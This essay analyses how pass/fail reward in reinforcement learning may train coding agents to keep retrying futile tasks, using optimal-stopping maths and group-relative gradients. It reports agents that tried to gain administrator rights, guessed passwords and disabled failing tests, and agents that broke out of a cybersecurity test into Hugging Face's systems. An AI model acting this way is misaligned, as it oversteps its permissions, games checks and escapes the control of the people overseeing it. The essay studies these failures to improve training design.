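# Zero reward for giving up and endless retrying in reinforcement-learned AI agents

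## The training setup and the argument in five premises

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task step by step, issuing a command, reading the output and then issuing the next command. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries a task, a program scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. On coding tasks, the score usually depends only on whether the finished code passes its tests. An agent that correctly reports that it could not fix the code gets zero, the same score as an agent that submits nonsense.

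If stopping always scores zero and one more try occasionally scores one, training should favour agents that always make one more try. In *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an essay posted to the forum LessWrong in July, 1a3orn (2026) argued that an agent whose training tasks contain no user to report to may learn to "never stop, no matter what", but called the idea speculative. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explained how the company's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. One of the causes it listed was that the agents rarely "gave up", even on tasks that appeared impossible.

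### A coding agent and a failing test

Suppose a function in a software project returns the wrong month for certain dates, so the function's test fails. An agent gets a description of the bug and a copy of the project in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no damage. Its job is to make the test pass.

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) used a similar setup in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an open model on several thousand real bug reports from GitHub. Their agent can run shell commands, edit files, search the project, and end the run with a "submit" command that takes no arguments.

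The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action it might take next, given everything it has read and done so far. Training changes only those probabilities. A rollout, also called a trajectory or episode, is one complete run on one task, from the prompt to the end. In the setup of Golubev and colleagues, every intermediate step scores zero, and the rollout as a whole scores 1 if the final code passes the tests and 0 if it fails them. A score given only at the end, for whether the agent solved the task, is called an outcome reward. *SWE-MILE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents for long tasks, describes outcome rewards as typical practice in the field.

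Every rollout has a finite budget, which may be a limit on turns, time, or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Golubev and colleagues first allowed about 65,000 tokens of history, then raised that to 131,000 and doubled the turn limit.

Finally, group-relative training turns scores into changes in the policy. The algorithm samples several rollouts of the same task, ten in this case, and compares each rollout's score with the group's average. If two of the ten fix the date bug, those two score above average, so the algorithm raises the probability of everything the agent did in them, including dead ends, and lowers the probability of what it did in the other eight. If all ten score the same, none is above or below average, and Golubev and colleagues drop the whole group.

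### Three ways a rollout can end

The agent can submit work as a fix, stop, or use up its budget. Stopping here means that the agent deliberately ends the rollout by reporting that it did not solve the task. If the agent uses up its budget, the surrounding software cuts the rollout off, which is called truncation.

A pass/fail grader checks only whether the tests pass. If the agent stops honestly, the date test still fails and the score is 0. If the run is truncated, the test normally still fails or the grader has no submission to test, so the score is also 0. An agent might work out in five minutes that the test depends on a server that no longer exists. Reporting this might be more useful to the project's owner than anything else the agent could produce, but it gets the same score as eighty turns of failed retries. If the submit command takes no arguments, the agent also has no field to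 write the report in.

Some benchmarks distinguish these endings. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tests agents that act in a simulated physical world. The agent can end a run only by filing a report with a status and a justification, and a run that uses up its steps without a report gets its own failure label. There is less reason to make this distinction in training, and developers who treat truncation specially usually do so to fix some other problem.

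*SWE-Master* (2026) describes how one team trained a coding agent. Early in training, about 20% of rollouts hit the limit, often because the agent kept writing and rewriting its own tests without ever submitting. These rollouts all scored zero, the average reward sank, and training eventually collapsed. But when the team tested the code that the truncated rollouts had left behind, 24.3% of them had fixed the bug. The team then changed the rule so that the system submits whatever code is there at the limit, and a working fix earns half the normal reward. The change was sensible, but it means that a rollout that reaches the limit can earn 0.5, while an honest report of failure still earns 0.

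By contrast, Golubev and colleagues penalized long rollouts. With a threshold of *L* turns and a limit of *T*, a rollout of *n* turns that passes the threshold loses (*n* − *L*)/(*T* − *L*). The penalty reaches 1 at the limit, so a fix on the last turn nets 0 and a failure there nets −1. An agent that gives up before the threshold gets 0. In that pipeline, the two outcomes no longer score the same, because stopping early gets more than running out of turns.

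Other teams discard overlong rollouts. Golubev and colleagues advise caution about this because, in their runs, these rollouts often came from an agent stuck in a loop, and training can't teach an agent to avoid loops if those rollouts are left out.

### When carrying on is the right thing to do

Developers often want agents to persist, and training that produced quitters would be no improvement. When the SWE-Master team raised its agent's limit from 25 turns to 150, the share of bugs it fixed on a standard benchmark rose to 61.4%, levelling off after about 125 turns. OpenAI says in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that the ability to work persistently for long periods is crucial for complex tasks. Agents also sometimes quit too early. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes one that wrote down a hypothesis, announced that it was stopping and ended the run after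 four turns and about 65 seconds. It scored 0.0, which seems fair because it could have carried out the research task.

The failure at issue is the narrower one of carrying on after the evidence shows that further work is futile. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, built a benchmark to test for it. They took bugs that an agent could fix, broke the environment in one of twelve ways, and marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to know what was wrong. In one run, the source folder was read-only and belonged to the system's administrator. By the fifth step, the agent had tried to edit a file, checked who owned it and failed to change the permissions, which was enough to conclude that a human had to step in. It kept retrying the edit, tried to gain administrator rights, disabled the failing test and stopped only when its 80 steps ran out.

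Across eight models, on faults that needed outside help, 98.6% of runs collected enough evidence, but about a third used up the budget anyway. Some of the other faults clear after a retry or two, so an agent that quits at the first error also does badly. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) defines a "False Continue Rate", the share of infeasible tasks on which an agent keeps going. This rate doesn't count quitting too early, so an agent could score a perfect zero by refusing every task.

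Chen and colleagues attribute the habit to training for completion. That may well be right, but they tested finished models and varied only the faults and the tools, so their experiment measures the habit but doesn't show what caused it. The argument from "training rewards only success" to "agents don't know when to stop" has several steps, any of which could fail.

### The five premises

1. Stopping pays nothing: it scores no better than any other failure.
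2. A further attempt costs nothing.
3. A further attempt sometimes succeeds.
4. Training finds this difference and reinforces it.
5. The resulting habit carries over to other tasks.

An attempt here is one more try at the task within the same rollout. The first three premises are about rewards, and if they hold, an agent with the highest possible expected score would never stop while it had budget left. Training may not produce such an agent, so the argument also needs premise 4. Premise 5 extends the argument from the training tasks to the tasks people give the agent.

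**Stopping earns no reward.** This premise depends on how the reward for stopping compares with the reward for failing, not on the zero itself. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, point out that the usual scheme for reasoning problems, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, treats a refusal and a wrong answer as equivalent failures. They trained models with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Premise 1 is false under that scheme because a refusal, though it still earns zero, scores higher than a wrong answer. It would also be false if a grader directly rewarded justified stops. OpenAI says it is expanding the use of graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

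**A further attempt does not lower the score.** Further attempts use computing time and try the user's patience, but this affects training only if the score accounts for it. The length penalty of Golubev and colleagues does so, which makes premise 2 false past the penalty's threshold. SWE-Master's half reward also acts as a penalty, at least for an agent that already has a working fix and keeps checking it until the budget runs out. Any deduction for a wrong submission would penalize guessing. Under a bare pass/fail score, a harmful attempt goes unpenalized unless the tests detect it. Such a score would not have penalized the agents that Chen and colleagues observed guessing administrator passwords.

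**A further attempt sometimes succeeds.** This premise depends on the chance of success per attempt, which is the probability that the next try works given that all earlier tries failed. For an impossible task that probability is zero, and the premise is false. Training sets tend to leave such tasks out, though. Before the second stage of training, Golubev and colleagues removed problems that their agent had never solved, and the SWE-Master team excluded bugs that its rollouts always fixed or always failed to fix. The practical reason, as Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) explains, is that the algorithm has nothing to reinforce if the model never succeeds. This filtering makes premise 3 true of most training tasks almost by construction, but nobody filters the tasks that users bring.

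A rollout can become unrecoverable even when the task is solvable. In the SWE-Master data, the success rate falls as rollouts get longer, and most successes come between 20 and 60 turns. Harder bugs also take longer, so the data don't cleanly measure the chance of success per attempt, but they don't support the idea that an attempt at the hundredth turn is as likely to succeed as one at the thirtieth.

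**Training compares stopping with continuing.** The algorithm learns by comparing rollouts within a group, so to lower the probability of stopping, it needs groups in which some rollouts stopped and others continued and succeeded. If a model never stops, there are no such groups, and its persistence must come from something else. This may be happening. Guan and colleagues gave five models arithmetic puzzles of increasing difficulty and found that, without a prompt inviting them to admit defeat, the models almost never declined to answer. But a single puzzle is much simpler than a long coding task, and these models had already been through their developers' training, so the result doesn't show whether reinforcement learning removed the refusals or there were none to remove.

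The other obstacle is noise, because a single reward covers thousands of tokens and only a few of them make up the decision to stop or carry on. Rollouts got longer during training in both SWE-Master and the second stage of Golubev and colleagues, which could support premise 4. However, Golubev and colleagues had just doubled the turn limit, and more of their rollouts also ended with a submission, which doesn't fit an agent that can't finish. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that outcome-reward training did not teach Search-R1, a search agent, to stop when its results were useless. This is a weaker effect than premise 4 claims, which is that training teaches agents not to stop.

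**The habit carries over.** A model could learn something narrower than "never stop", such as to keep going in coding sandboxes where a test decides the score but hand a problem back when a person is available. Premise 5 would then be false, or true only for work that resembles the training tasks. When Chen and colleagues gave agents a tool for escalating to a human, and instructions that made clear that not completing the task was acceptable, the share of runs that exhausted their budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. A model that had learned never to stop under any circumstances should not have changed its behavior, so in most of these models the habit seems to depend on the options and instructions they are given. The exception was Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used the tool.

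## The expected value of stopping and of trying again

The first three premises can be tested with arithmetic, without a trained model, by considering an ideal agent that knows its chances and always takes the action with the highest expected score. This agent faces an optimal-stopping problem, in which it can stop at any point and take a known payoff or continue and face an uncertain one.

The agent gets a reward of 1 for solving the task and *b* for stopping, where *b* is at least 0 and less than 1. Each attempt reduces its total reward by *c*. The chance that the next attempt succeeds, given all the failures so far, is *h*. Premise 1 is that *b* = 0, premise 2 is that *c* = 0, and premise 3 is that *h* is above 0.

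### One more attempt

After some number of failures, the agent can stop and collect *b*. Or it can make one more attempt and stop if that fails too, which is worth

*h* × 1 + (1 − *h*) × *b* − *c*.

Subtracting *b* leaves *h*(1 − *b*) − *c*. So one more attempt is worth making when

***h*(1 − *b*) > *c*.**

A successful attempt earns 1, but the agent gives up the *b* it could have had by stopping, so it gains 1 − *b*. Since an attempt succeeds with probability *h*, the average gain is *h*(1 − *b*). If *h* is 2% and *b* is 0.2, the average gain is 0.016, so the attempt is worth making if the penalty for trying is 0.01 but not if it is 0.02.

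Ross (1968), in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, proved a version of this for a person looking for an object hidden in one of several boxes. Each search has a cost and may overlook the object, and the searcher can quit at any time and receive nothing. Ross showed that no optimal strategy quits if some box's chance of success, multiplied by the prize, exceeds the cost of searching it. He also noted that a penalty for quitting empty-handed is equivalent to adding that amount to the prize. The same is true in the formula above, where 1 − *b* is larger than 1 if *b* is negative.

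This comparison covers only the next attempt. It is always right when it favours trying again, because trying once and then stopping is already better than stopping now. But it can wrongly favour stopping, because several attempts together may have a higher expected value than stopping even if the first alone does not.

Ross gives an example in which an object is in one of two boxes, the first with probability 40% and the second with probability 60%. A search of the first box always finds the object if it is there, and a search of the second finds it 65% of the time. The prize is 100 and each search costs 50. A single search brings in at most 40 on average, so a searcher following the one-step rule would quit. A plan of two searches also loses money on average, but a plan of up to three, starting with the first box, makes an average profit of 2.15. If the first box is empty, the object must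 be in the second, and the chance that a search there succeeds rises from 39% to 65%. Similarly, a programmer who rules out one of two suspect files has a better chance of finding the bug in the other.

The one-step rule is safe when this can't happen. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of Thomas Ferguson's textbook on optimal stopping, calls a problem monotone if, once the one-step comparison favors stopping, it favors stopping at every later point, whatever happens in between. In the agent's problem, *b* and *c* are fixed, so the comparison changes only when *h* does. If *h* falls with each failure, then once *h*(1 − *b*) drops to *c* or below, it stays there, and the problem is monotone.

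For a run with a deadline, the chapter works backwards to prove that the one-step rule is optimal when the problem is monotone. When only one attempt remains, looking one step ahead covers everything that is left, so the rule is optimal there. One attempt earlier, if the agent would stop under the rule, it would also stop at the next point because the problem is monotone, so it still needs to look only one step ahead. The same reasoning carries back to the start. Without a deadline, the proof needs extra conditions, which the agent's problem meets if *c* is above zero, because the possible reward is bounded while the costs keep adding up.

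### Free attempts, discounts and a reward for stopping

Under a bare pass/fail score, *b* and *c* are both zero, so the gain from one more attempt is *h* and the agent never prefers to stop. If *h* is 0, stopping and trying both have an expected value of zero, so the agent is indifferent.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves the same thing for single questions. If a grader marks answers only right or wrong, abstaining scores 0. At least one possible answer has some chance of scoring 1, so abstaining always has a lower expected score than the best guess. This assumes that some answer could be right, which is premise 3 in another form. The assumption is easier to accept for a quiz question, which has a right answer, than for a coding task that depends on a deleted server.

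A theorem in *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) shows how little a futile retry matters to such a score. The paper is about agents that acquire tools one after another and must decide when they have enough. The theorem expresses the gap between the agent's payoff and the best payoff it could have had as a sum over the agent's wrong decisions. Each wrong decision contributes the difference between the payoff from stopping there and the best payoff from going on. On an impossible task with *b* = *c* = 0, both payoffs are 0, so a thousand pointless retries add nothing to the gap. On a solvable task, stopping before an attempt that would have worked adds 1.

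When giving up earns zero reward, discounting alone does not make it better than trying again. A discount multiplies any later reward by a factor *g*, slightly below 1, for each attempt the agent makes. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) use a discount to represent API fees, delay and the burden on the user. Their agent can gather information before it commits to an answer, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, multiplied by *g* for each step taken. The discount affects when the agent should commit. For example, looking something up before answering a factual question is worthwhile only if *g* times the chance of being right afterwards is at least the chance of being right from memory.

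But the discount gives the agent no reason to give up. A run without a correct answer scores 0 however short it is, because discounting 0 leaves it at 0. With *b* = 0, one more attempt is worth *g* × *h*, which is positive whenever *h* is.

**A reward for stopping does not shorten the run if extra attempts don't reduce the reward.** Suppose the grader gives a reward of 0.2 for an honest report of failure. One more attempt then raises the expected reward by 0.8 × *h*, which is less than before but still above zero. The agent can get the 0.2 at any time, so it should keep trying until the deadline and report failure at the last moment if nothing has worked.

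Premise 1 is therefore less important than it first appears. Zero reward for giving up explains why an agent might let its budget run out or submit a guess rather than report failure, but the agent keeps working until then because continuing isn't penalized.

Without a deadline, an agent with free attempts and a reward for stopping has no best plan. Trying once more before stopping improves any plan to stop, but an agent that puts off stopping forever never collects the 0.2 reward for it. The same problem arises in Ross's example, where one of two boxes costs nothing to search. Searching only the free box forever earns 1 on average. Searching it many times before paying to search the other box brings the average closer to 9.1 with each extra free search, but no strategy reaches 9.1. Training runs avoid this problem because they have budgets.

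Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) seem at first to reach the opposite conclusion. Their paper has the same main title as the work of Guan and colleagues, *Knowing When to Quit*. They let a language model quit partway through a problem for a fixed reward, and analyse a rule under which it quits once its chance of eventually being right falls below that reward. With a reward of 0.2, the model would quit when that chance fell below 20%.

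That rule compares quitting now with going on to the end without another chance to quit. If the model can also quit later, and the reward doesn't penalize extra tokens, waiting is at least as good as quitting now, because the solution might still recover. Davidov and colleagues account for this when they compare their rule with methods that decide at one fixed, later point, by subtracting an "expected recovery surplus" from the advantage they can guarantee for their rule. The practical reason to quit early is to save computation, which their reward doesn't count.

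**A reward for stopping and a discount together do shorten the run.** Stopping now pays *b*. Trying once more and then stopping pays *g*[*h* + (1 − *h*)*b*], because the delay now shrinks the reward for the report as well. Setting the two equal and solving for *h*, the agent should stop once

*h* ≤ *b*(1 − *g*) / (*g*(1 − *b*)).

With a reward for stopping of *b* = 0.2 and a discount per attempt of *g* = 0.99, the agent stops when its chance of success per attempt drops to about 0.25%. With *b* = 0 the threshold is zero, so, as shown earlier, a discount alone doesn't make the agent stop while it still has any chance of success.

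The risk of truncation can act as a discount. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* illustrates this with a burglar who risks losing everything he has stolen each time he goes out again. If he gets away with probability 0.99 each time, the problem is mathematically equivalent to one in which each burglary multiplies his total by 0.99. Likewise, an agent whose session has a 1% chance per attempt of ending without warning, before it can submit a fix or a report, should act as if *g* were 0.99. If the system would still save a finished fix, leaving only the report at risk, the threshold hardly moves. The risk acts as a discount only if the cut-off is unpredictable, because an agent that can see exactly how many steps it has left can safely put off its report until the last one.

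### Updating the odds after each failure

How long the agent should keep trying depends on how fast *h* falls. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that a task is solvable, and each attempt at a solvable task has a 2% chance of working. The first attempt then succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.02, or 1.4%.

*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* includes the same puzzle as an exercise, which it credits to Chew's *A Sequential Search Procedure* (1967). An object may or may not be in a box, and each search may miss it. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* has a version with several places to search and one "unsearchable" place where the object might be. The chance that the object is there corresponds to the chance that the task is impossible.

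Each failure is weak evidence that the task can't be solved. There are two ways to reach *n* failures. Either the task was unsolvable all along, with probability 0.3, or it was solvable and the agent was unlucky *n* times in a row, with probability 0.7 × 0.98ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the task is solvable is now

0.7 × 0.98ⁿ / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.98ⁿ),

and *h* is 2% of that.

| Failures so far | Chance the task is solvable | Chance the next attempt works (*h*) |
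|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 1.40% |
| 50 | 45.9% | 0.92% |
| 100 | 23.6% | 0.47% |
| 150 | 10.1% | 0.20% |
| 187 | 5.07% | 0.1013% |
| 188 | 4.97% | 0.0994% |
| 500 | 0.01% | 0.0002% |

Since *h* falls with every failure, the problem is monotone and the one-step rule applies. With *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.001, the agent should stop once *h* is at or below 0.1%, which happens after 188 failures. With *c* = 0 it should never stop, because stopping earns nothing and even after 500 failures the next attempt has about a two-in-a-million chance of success.

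Two agents each have a budget of 1,000 attempts per task. The first stops after 188 failures. It solves 68.4% of its tasks and makes about 91 attempts per task on average. The second never stops early, and it solves 70.0% with about 335 attempts. If each attempt lowers the score by 0.001, the first agent's average score is 0.594 and the second's is 0.365. Without that penalty, the scores are 0.684 and 0.700, so the second agent scores higher, although it makes nearly four times as many attempts to solve 1.6 percentage points more of its tasks.

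The next table shows how the stopping point moves as the rewards change, with the same 70% and 2%.

| Reward for stopping (*b*) | Cost per attempt (*c*) | Discount (*g*) | When the agent should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | never |
| 0 | 0 | 0.99 | never |
| 0.2 | 0 | none | at the deadline |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.99 | after 138 failures |
| 0 | 0.0001 | none | after 304 failures |
| 0 | 0.001 | none | after 188 failures |
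| 0 | 0.01 | none | after 42 failures |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | none | after 176 failures |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | none | after 151 failures |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | none | after 42 failures |

Even a very small penalty per attempt eventually stops the agent. Cutting the penalty *c* from 0.001 to 0.0001 adds only 116 attempts, because *h* shrinks roughly exponentially once the agent becomes doubtful. The penalty matters only if the budget allows enough attempts. If the run ends after 150 attempts, an agent penalized 0.001 per attempt never reaches its stopping point and behaves exactly like one with no penalty.

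A reward for stopping has only a modest effect unless it is large. The agent stops when *h* falls to *c*/(1 − *b*), so a reward of *b* = 0.2 has the same effect as raising the cost *c* by a quarter. To match a tenfold increase in the cost, an honest report of failure would have to earn 0.9, nearly as much as solving the task.

The starting belief also matters. With *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.001, an agent that is 99% sure the task is solvable should stop after 374 failures. If it is completely sure, failures can't change its belief, so *h* stays at 2%. Each attempt then gains 0.02 on average, which is more than *c*, so the agent should keep trying until it succeeds. Ross proves more generally that if the object is certainly in one of the boxes and search costs are low enough relative to the prizes and the chances of finding it, the best strategy is to search until the object is found.

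Training comes close to this situation when developers remove every task that their agent has never solved. Even with a small penalty per attempt, stopping might then still be the wrong choice on nearly every training task. However, solvable tasks vary in difficulty, and a long series of failures suggests a hard one, so *h* would still fall somewhat.

A real agent has to estimate the 70% and the 2% that the ideal agent knows. There is some evidence that models contain the information they would need to do this. Davidov and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether a model's final answer would be right, using the model's internal activations partway through the solution. The model Phi-3-mini solved 16% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems. When the researchers used the predictions to make it quit on 90% of the problems, it solved 64% of the rest.

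Models' stated estimates of their chances are less reliable. Ding and colleagues asked a model how confident it was about factual questions and measured the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.618, and it fell to 0.029 after they rescaled the confidence scores using separate data. They also found that Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, could follow the optimal policy in a box-searching puzzle when they told it the odds. On more realistic tasks, agents they trained by reinforcement learning without such information did not learn to act optimally. So some of these agents' mistakes may come from bad estimates rather than bad reasoning about costs. Under a bare pass/fail score, though, better estimates wouldn't make an agent stop, because continuing is worthwhile whenever *h* is above zero.

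### Real costs, repeated mistakes and wrong submissions

Every attempt uses resources in practice, but *c* includes only what the score deducts. A limited budget doesn't add to *c* under a bare pass/fail score, because unused tokens bring no reward. The budget does give the agent a reason to choose attempts carefully, since a step used on a bad idea is no longer available for a good one, but it gives no reason to stop when the good ideas run out.

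The example also assumes that every attempt at a solvable task has the same 2% chance of success, regardless of how earlier attempts went. Real attempts are not independent in this way, because an agent that misreads an error message may base its next five fixes on the same misreading.

*Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) measured something close to *h*. For each round of debugging, it divided the number of problems the model fixed by the number still unsolved. This share fell exponentially over successive rounds for all three models tested, and the system's designers capped debugging at five attempts.

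*The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2025) tested 18 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and fitted the same kind of curve to the 17 that provided enough data. Most models lost 60–80% of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts. Qwen2.5-Coder solved 76% of the problems on its first try, and its fitted curve falls by about 37% with each further attempt. If that decline continued, *h* would drop below 0.1% after 15 failures, so an agent penalized 0.001 per attempt should stop then instead of after 188. The exact number is unreliable because it extends the curve well beyond the first few attempts and because HumanEval problems are much shorter than the tasks agents work on. But the comparison shows that the 188 depends heavily on the assumption of a constant 2%.

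The stopping rule doesn't depend on that assumption. *h* is defined as the chance of success given all the earlier failures, so it already accounts for repeated mistakes. If attempts get worse quickly, an agent penalized for each attempt should stop sooner, but an agent with no such penalty should continue as long as *h* is above zero. If the agent is stuck and *h* falls to zero, the unpenalized agent is indifferent between stopping and retrying.

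Part of the decay also occurs because the easy problems are solved first, leaving harder ones for later rounds. Another part seems to come from the agent's own history, because Adnan and Kuhn found that deleting the conversation and starting again from the original problem could restore some of the lost effectiveness. A restart can therefore raise *h* after a series of failures, as the empty box did in Ross's example. The problem is then no longer monotone, and an agent that looks only one step ahead might quit when it should start over. If attempts carry no penalty, the possibility of restarting is another reason for the agent to continue.

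Finally, a wrong submission may carry a penalty. Whether this shortens the run depends on whether each attempt is also a submission. A coding agent can usually edit the code and run the tests many times before submitting once. The penalty then discourages submitting a guess at the deadline but doesn't apply to the earlier attempts, so it changes how the run ends, as a reward for stopping does.

If every attempt is a submission and each wrong one is penalized by *w*, the average penalty per attempt is (1 − *h*)*w*. An attempt is then worth making only if *h*(1 − *b*) exceeds (1 − *h*)*w*. With *w* = 1 and *b* = 0, the agent needs a better than even chance of success. The agent in the example has a 1.4% chance on its first attempt, so it should report failure without trying.

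## What training reinforces when some attempts succeed and others fail

The ideal agent keeps trying because it can calculate that another attempt is worth more than stopping. A trained agent does whatever training has made likely, without necessarily calculating anything, so an incentive in the reward affects its behavior only if the training algorithm changes the policy accordingly. Premise 4 is that the algorithm does this.

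### One decision to stop or continue

Suppose that after some failures the agent stops with probability *q* and otherwise continues. If it continues, it eventually solves the task with probability *p*. This *p* covers all the attempts left in the rollout, whereas *h* covered only the next one. Solving the task scores 1 and everything else scores 0, so the expected reward is

(1 − *q*) × *p*.

Training doesn't adjust *q* directly. A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible action and converts the logits into probabilities. With two actions, only the difference between their logits matters. Call that difference the stopping logit, *z*, so that *q* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A small increase in *z* raises *q* by *q*(1 − *q*) times that increase, and each unit of *q* lowers the expected reward by *p*. The gradient, which is the change in expected reward per unit of *z*, is therefore

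**−*p* *q*(1 − *q*).**

Training moves *z* in whichever direction raises the reward. If the agent sometimes stops, sometimes continues and sometimes succeeds when it continues, the gradient is negative, so training makes stopping less likely. If *p* is 0, the gradient is 0 and training doesn't change how likely the agent is to stop.

The factor *q*(1 − *q*) is largest, at 0.25, when the agent stops half the time, and is about 0.01 when it stops 1% of the time. Training therefore lowers *q* more slowly as stopping becomes rarer, and *q* never reaches zero. If gradient steps use a small, constant step size, lowering *q* from 10% to 1% takes about seven times as much training as lowering it from 50% to 10%. Lowering it from 1% to 0.1% takes about 68 times as much as the drop from 50% to 10%.

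*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives the same factor for a model that chooses between answering a question and abstaining. It also shows that the factor weakens the KL penalty, a common safeguard that lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the original model's. The penalty's pull on the logit also contains *q*(1 − *q*), so it shrinks along with the push it is supposed to resist. The paper's formula implies that if a task had its own logit and errors carried no penalty, the push and pull would balance once the logit had moved by *p*/*β*, where *β* is the weight of the KL penalty. With *p* = 0.2 and *β* = 0.05, the highest *β* in the range the paper calls typical, an agent that originally stopped half the time would end up stopping 1.8% of the time. With *β* = 0.01, it would practically never stop.

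### A group of eight rollouts

In practice, the algorithm estimates this gradient from a few rollouts. Suppose an agent tries to fix the date bug eight times. One rollout succeeds, three stop and report failure, and four use up their budget. The successful rollout gets a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0, so the average reward is 0.125.

GRPO, a widely used form of group-relative training, subtracts this average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, about 0.331. The successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331, or about 2.65. Each of the other seven gets −0.125/0.331, or about −0.38, whether it stopped or ran out of budget.

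Stopping and truncation thus receive the same advantage, but training on this group reinforces continuing over stopping, because the one success came from a rollout that continued. The five rollouts that continued have a total advantage of 2.65 − 4 × 0.38, or about 1.13, and the three that stopped have a total of about −1.13.

The total advantage of the stopped rollouts determines how the stopping logit *z* moves. Each stopped rollout pushes *z* by its advantage times (1 − *q*), and each continued rollout pushes it by its advantage times −*q*. Advantages within a group add up to zero, so the terms containing *q* cancel, leaving only the stopped rollouts' total.

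| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure, stopped or truncated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A rollout that stops gets its lowest advantage when the other seven solve the task. This is reasonable, because that is when stopping was most clearly a mistake. If no rollout succeeds, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the algorithm changes nothing. This is true even if three rollouts were right to stop and the other five wasted computing time until they were truncated.

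Such groups can be common. *Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains tool-using agents, reports that 38% of its training tasks would have no variation in reward without partial credit.

### When successes are rare

Dividing by the standard deviation increases the effect of tasks that the agent seldom solves. A rollout succeeds with probability *P* = (1 − *q*)*p*, and in a large group the standard deviation is close to √(*P*(1 − *P*)). Dividing the earlier gradient by this gives

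−*p* *q*(1 − *q*) / √(*P*(1 − *P*)).

When *p* is small, 1 − *P* is close to 1, and the expression is approximately −*q*√((1 − *q*)*p*). The push against stopping then shrinks with the square root of *p* instead of with *p* itself. If *p* is a hundred times smaller, the push is only about ten times weaker.

Davis and Recht (2025) generalize this result in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* Without the division, training maximizes the success probability *P*. With it, in the idealized case of very large groups, training maximizes 2 arcsin √*P*, which rises steeply when *P* is near zero. Both functions increase with *P*, so the division changes how much each task counts, but training still pushes toward a higher success probability on every task. Davis and Recht see no particular reason to prefer either function.

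In practice, groups are often small, and a small group usually contains no successes when successes are rare. The table below gives the average push against stopping for an agent that stops half the time. The last column averages over all possible outcomes for a group of eight.

| Chance of success after continuing (*p*) | No division by the spread | Division, very large groups | Division, groups of eight |
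|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0500 | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| 2% | 0.0050 | 0.050 | 0.013 |
| 0.2% | 0.0005 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In groups of eight, the push at 0.2% is about a tenth of the push at 2%, so the square-root rule no longer holds. Che and colleagues find the same change for a model that rarely answers. The push is proportional to the square root of the model's chance of answering when that chance is well above one divided by the group size, and to the chance itself when it is well below. An agent that solves a task once in a thousand rollouts therefore learns little from that task in each training step, though everything it learns about stopping pushes it in the same direction.

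### Solvable tasks and impossible tasks

When an agent is scored only on pass or fail, the reward never makes it more likely to stop. On solvable tasks, attempts that succeed score higher than attempts that give up, so training discourages stopping. On an impossible task, every attempt gets the same failing score however much effort it wastes, so no attempt has an advantage and the reward doesn't affect how likely the agent is to stop.

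If the agent used a single stopping logit for every task, the total push would be −*q*(1 − *q*) times the average *p*. If half the tasks are impossible and the agent solves the others 20% of the time when it continues, the average *p* is 10%. The impossible tasks halve the speed at which the agent learns not to stop, but it still learns this and applies it to the impossible tasks too.

This asymmetry depends on the score having no other components. *Bench2Robust* gives partial credit for each required action the agent completes, so on an impossible task an agent that quits early may score lower than one that completes more of the steps first. The length penalty used by Golubev and colleagues has the opposite effect. When every rollout in a group fails, training with this penalty favours those that stopped early over those that ran out of turns. A KL penalty can also restore some stopping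 on impossible tasks, because no reward opposes its pull toward the original model.

Real models fall between having one stopping logit for all tasks and having a separate one for each. They use the same parameters for every task, and how much training on one task affects behavior on another depends on how similarly the model represents the two. If impossible tasks came with a distinctive error message, training could remove stopping on all other tasks while preserving it on the impossible ones.

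In an experiment on graphs, habits spread from tasks that earned rewards to tasks that didn't. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never found a correct path, so every reward was zero. It made no progress under ordinary group-relative training or under three methods designed for scarce rewards.

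Prakash and Buvanesh then replaced half of the training graphs with smaller ones, with five branches of five nodes. The model learned to solve these and then the large ones. When the easier graphs had only two branches, the model often explored just two branches before answering, a strategy that fails on a graph with ten. It had carried over a habit that earned rewards only on the easy graphs, much as an agent would carry over persistence under premise 4. However, this habit was a way of searching rather than a refusal to stop, and the experiment used one small model and an artificial task.

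Che and colleagues directly measured the decision to abstain. Their models could decline a question with their first token, and wrong answers carried a penalty. In the main runs, penalties on hard questions also made the models decline easier questions that they could still answer.

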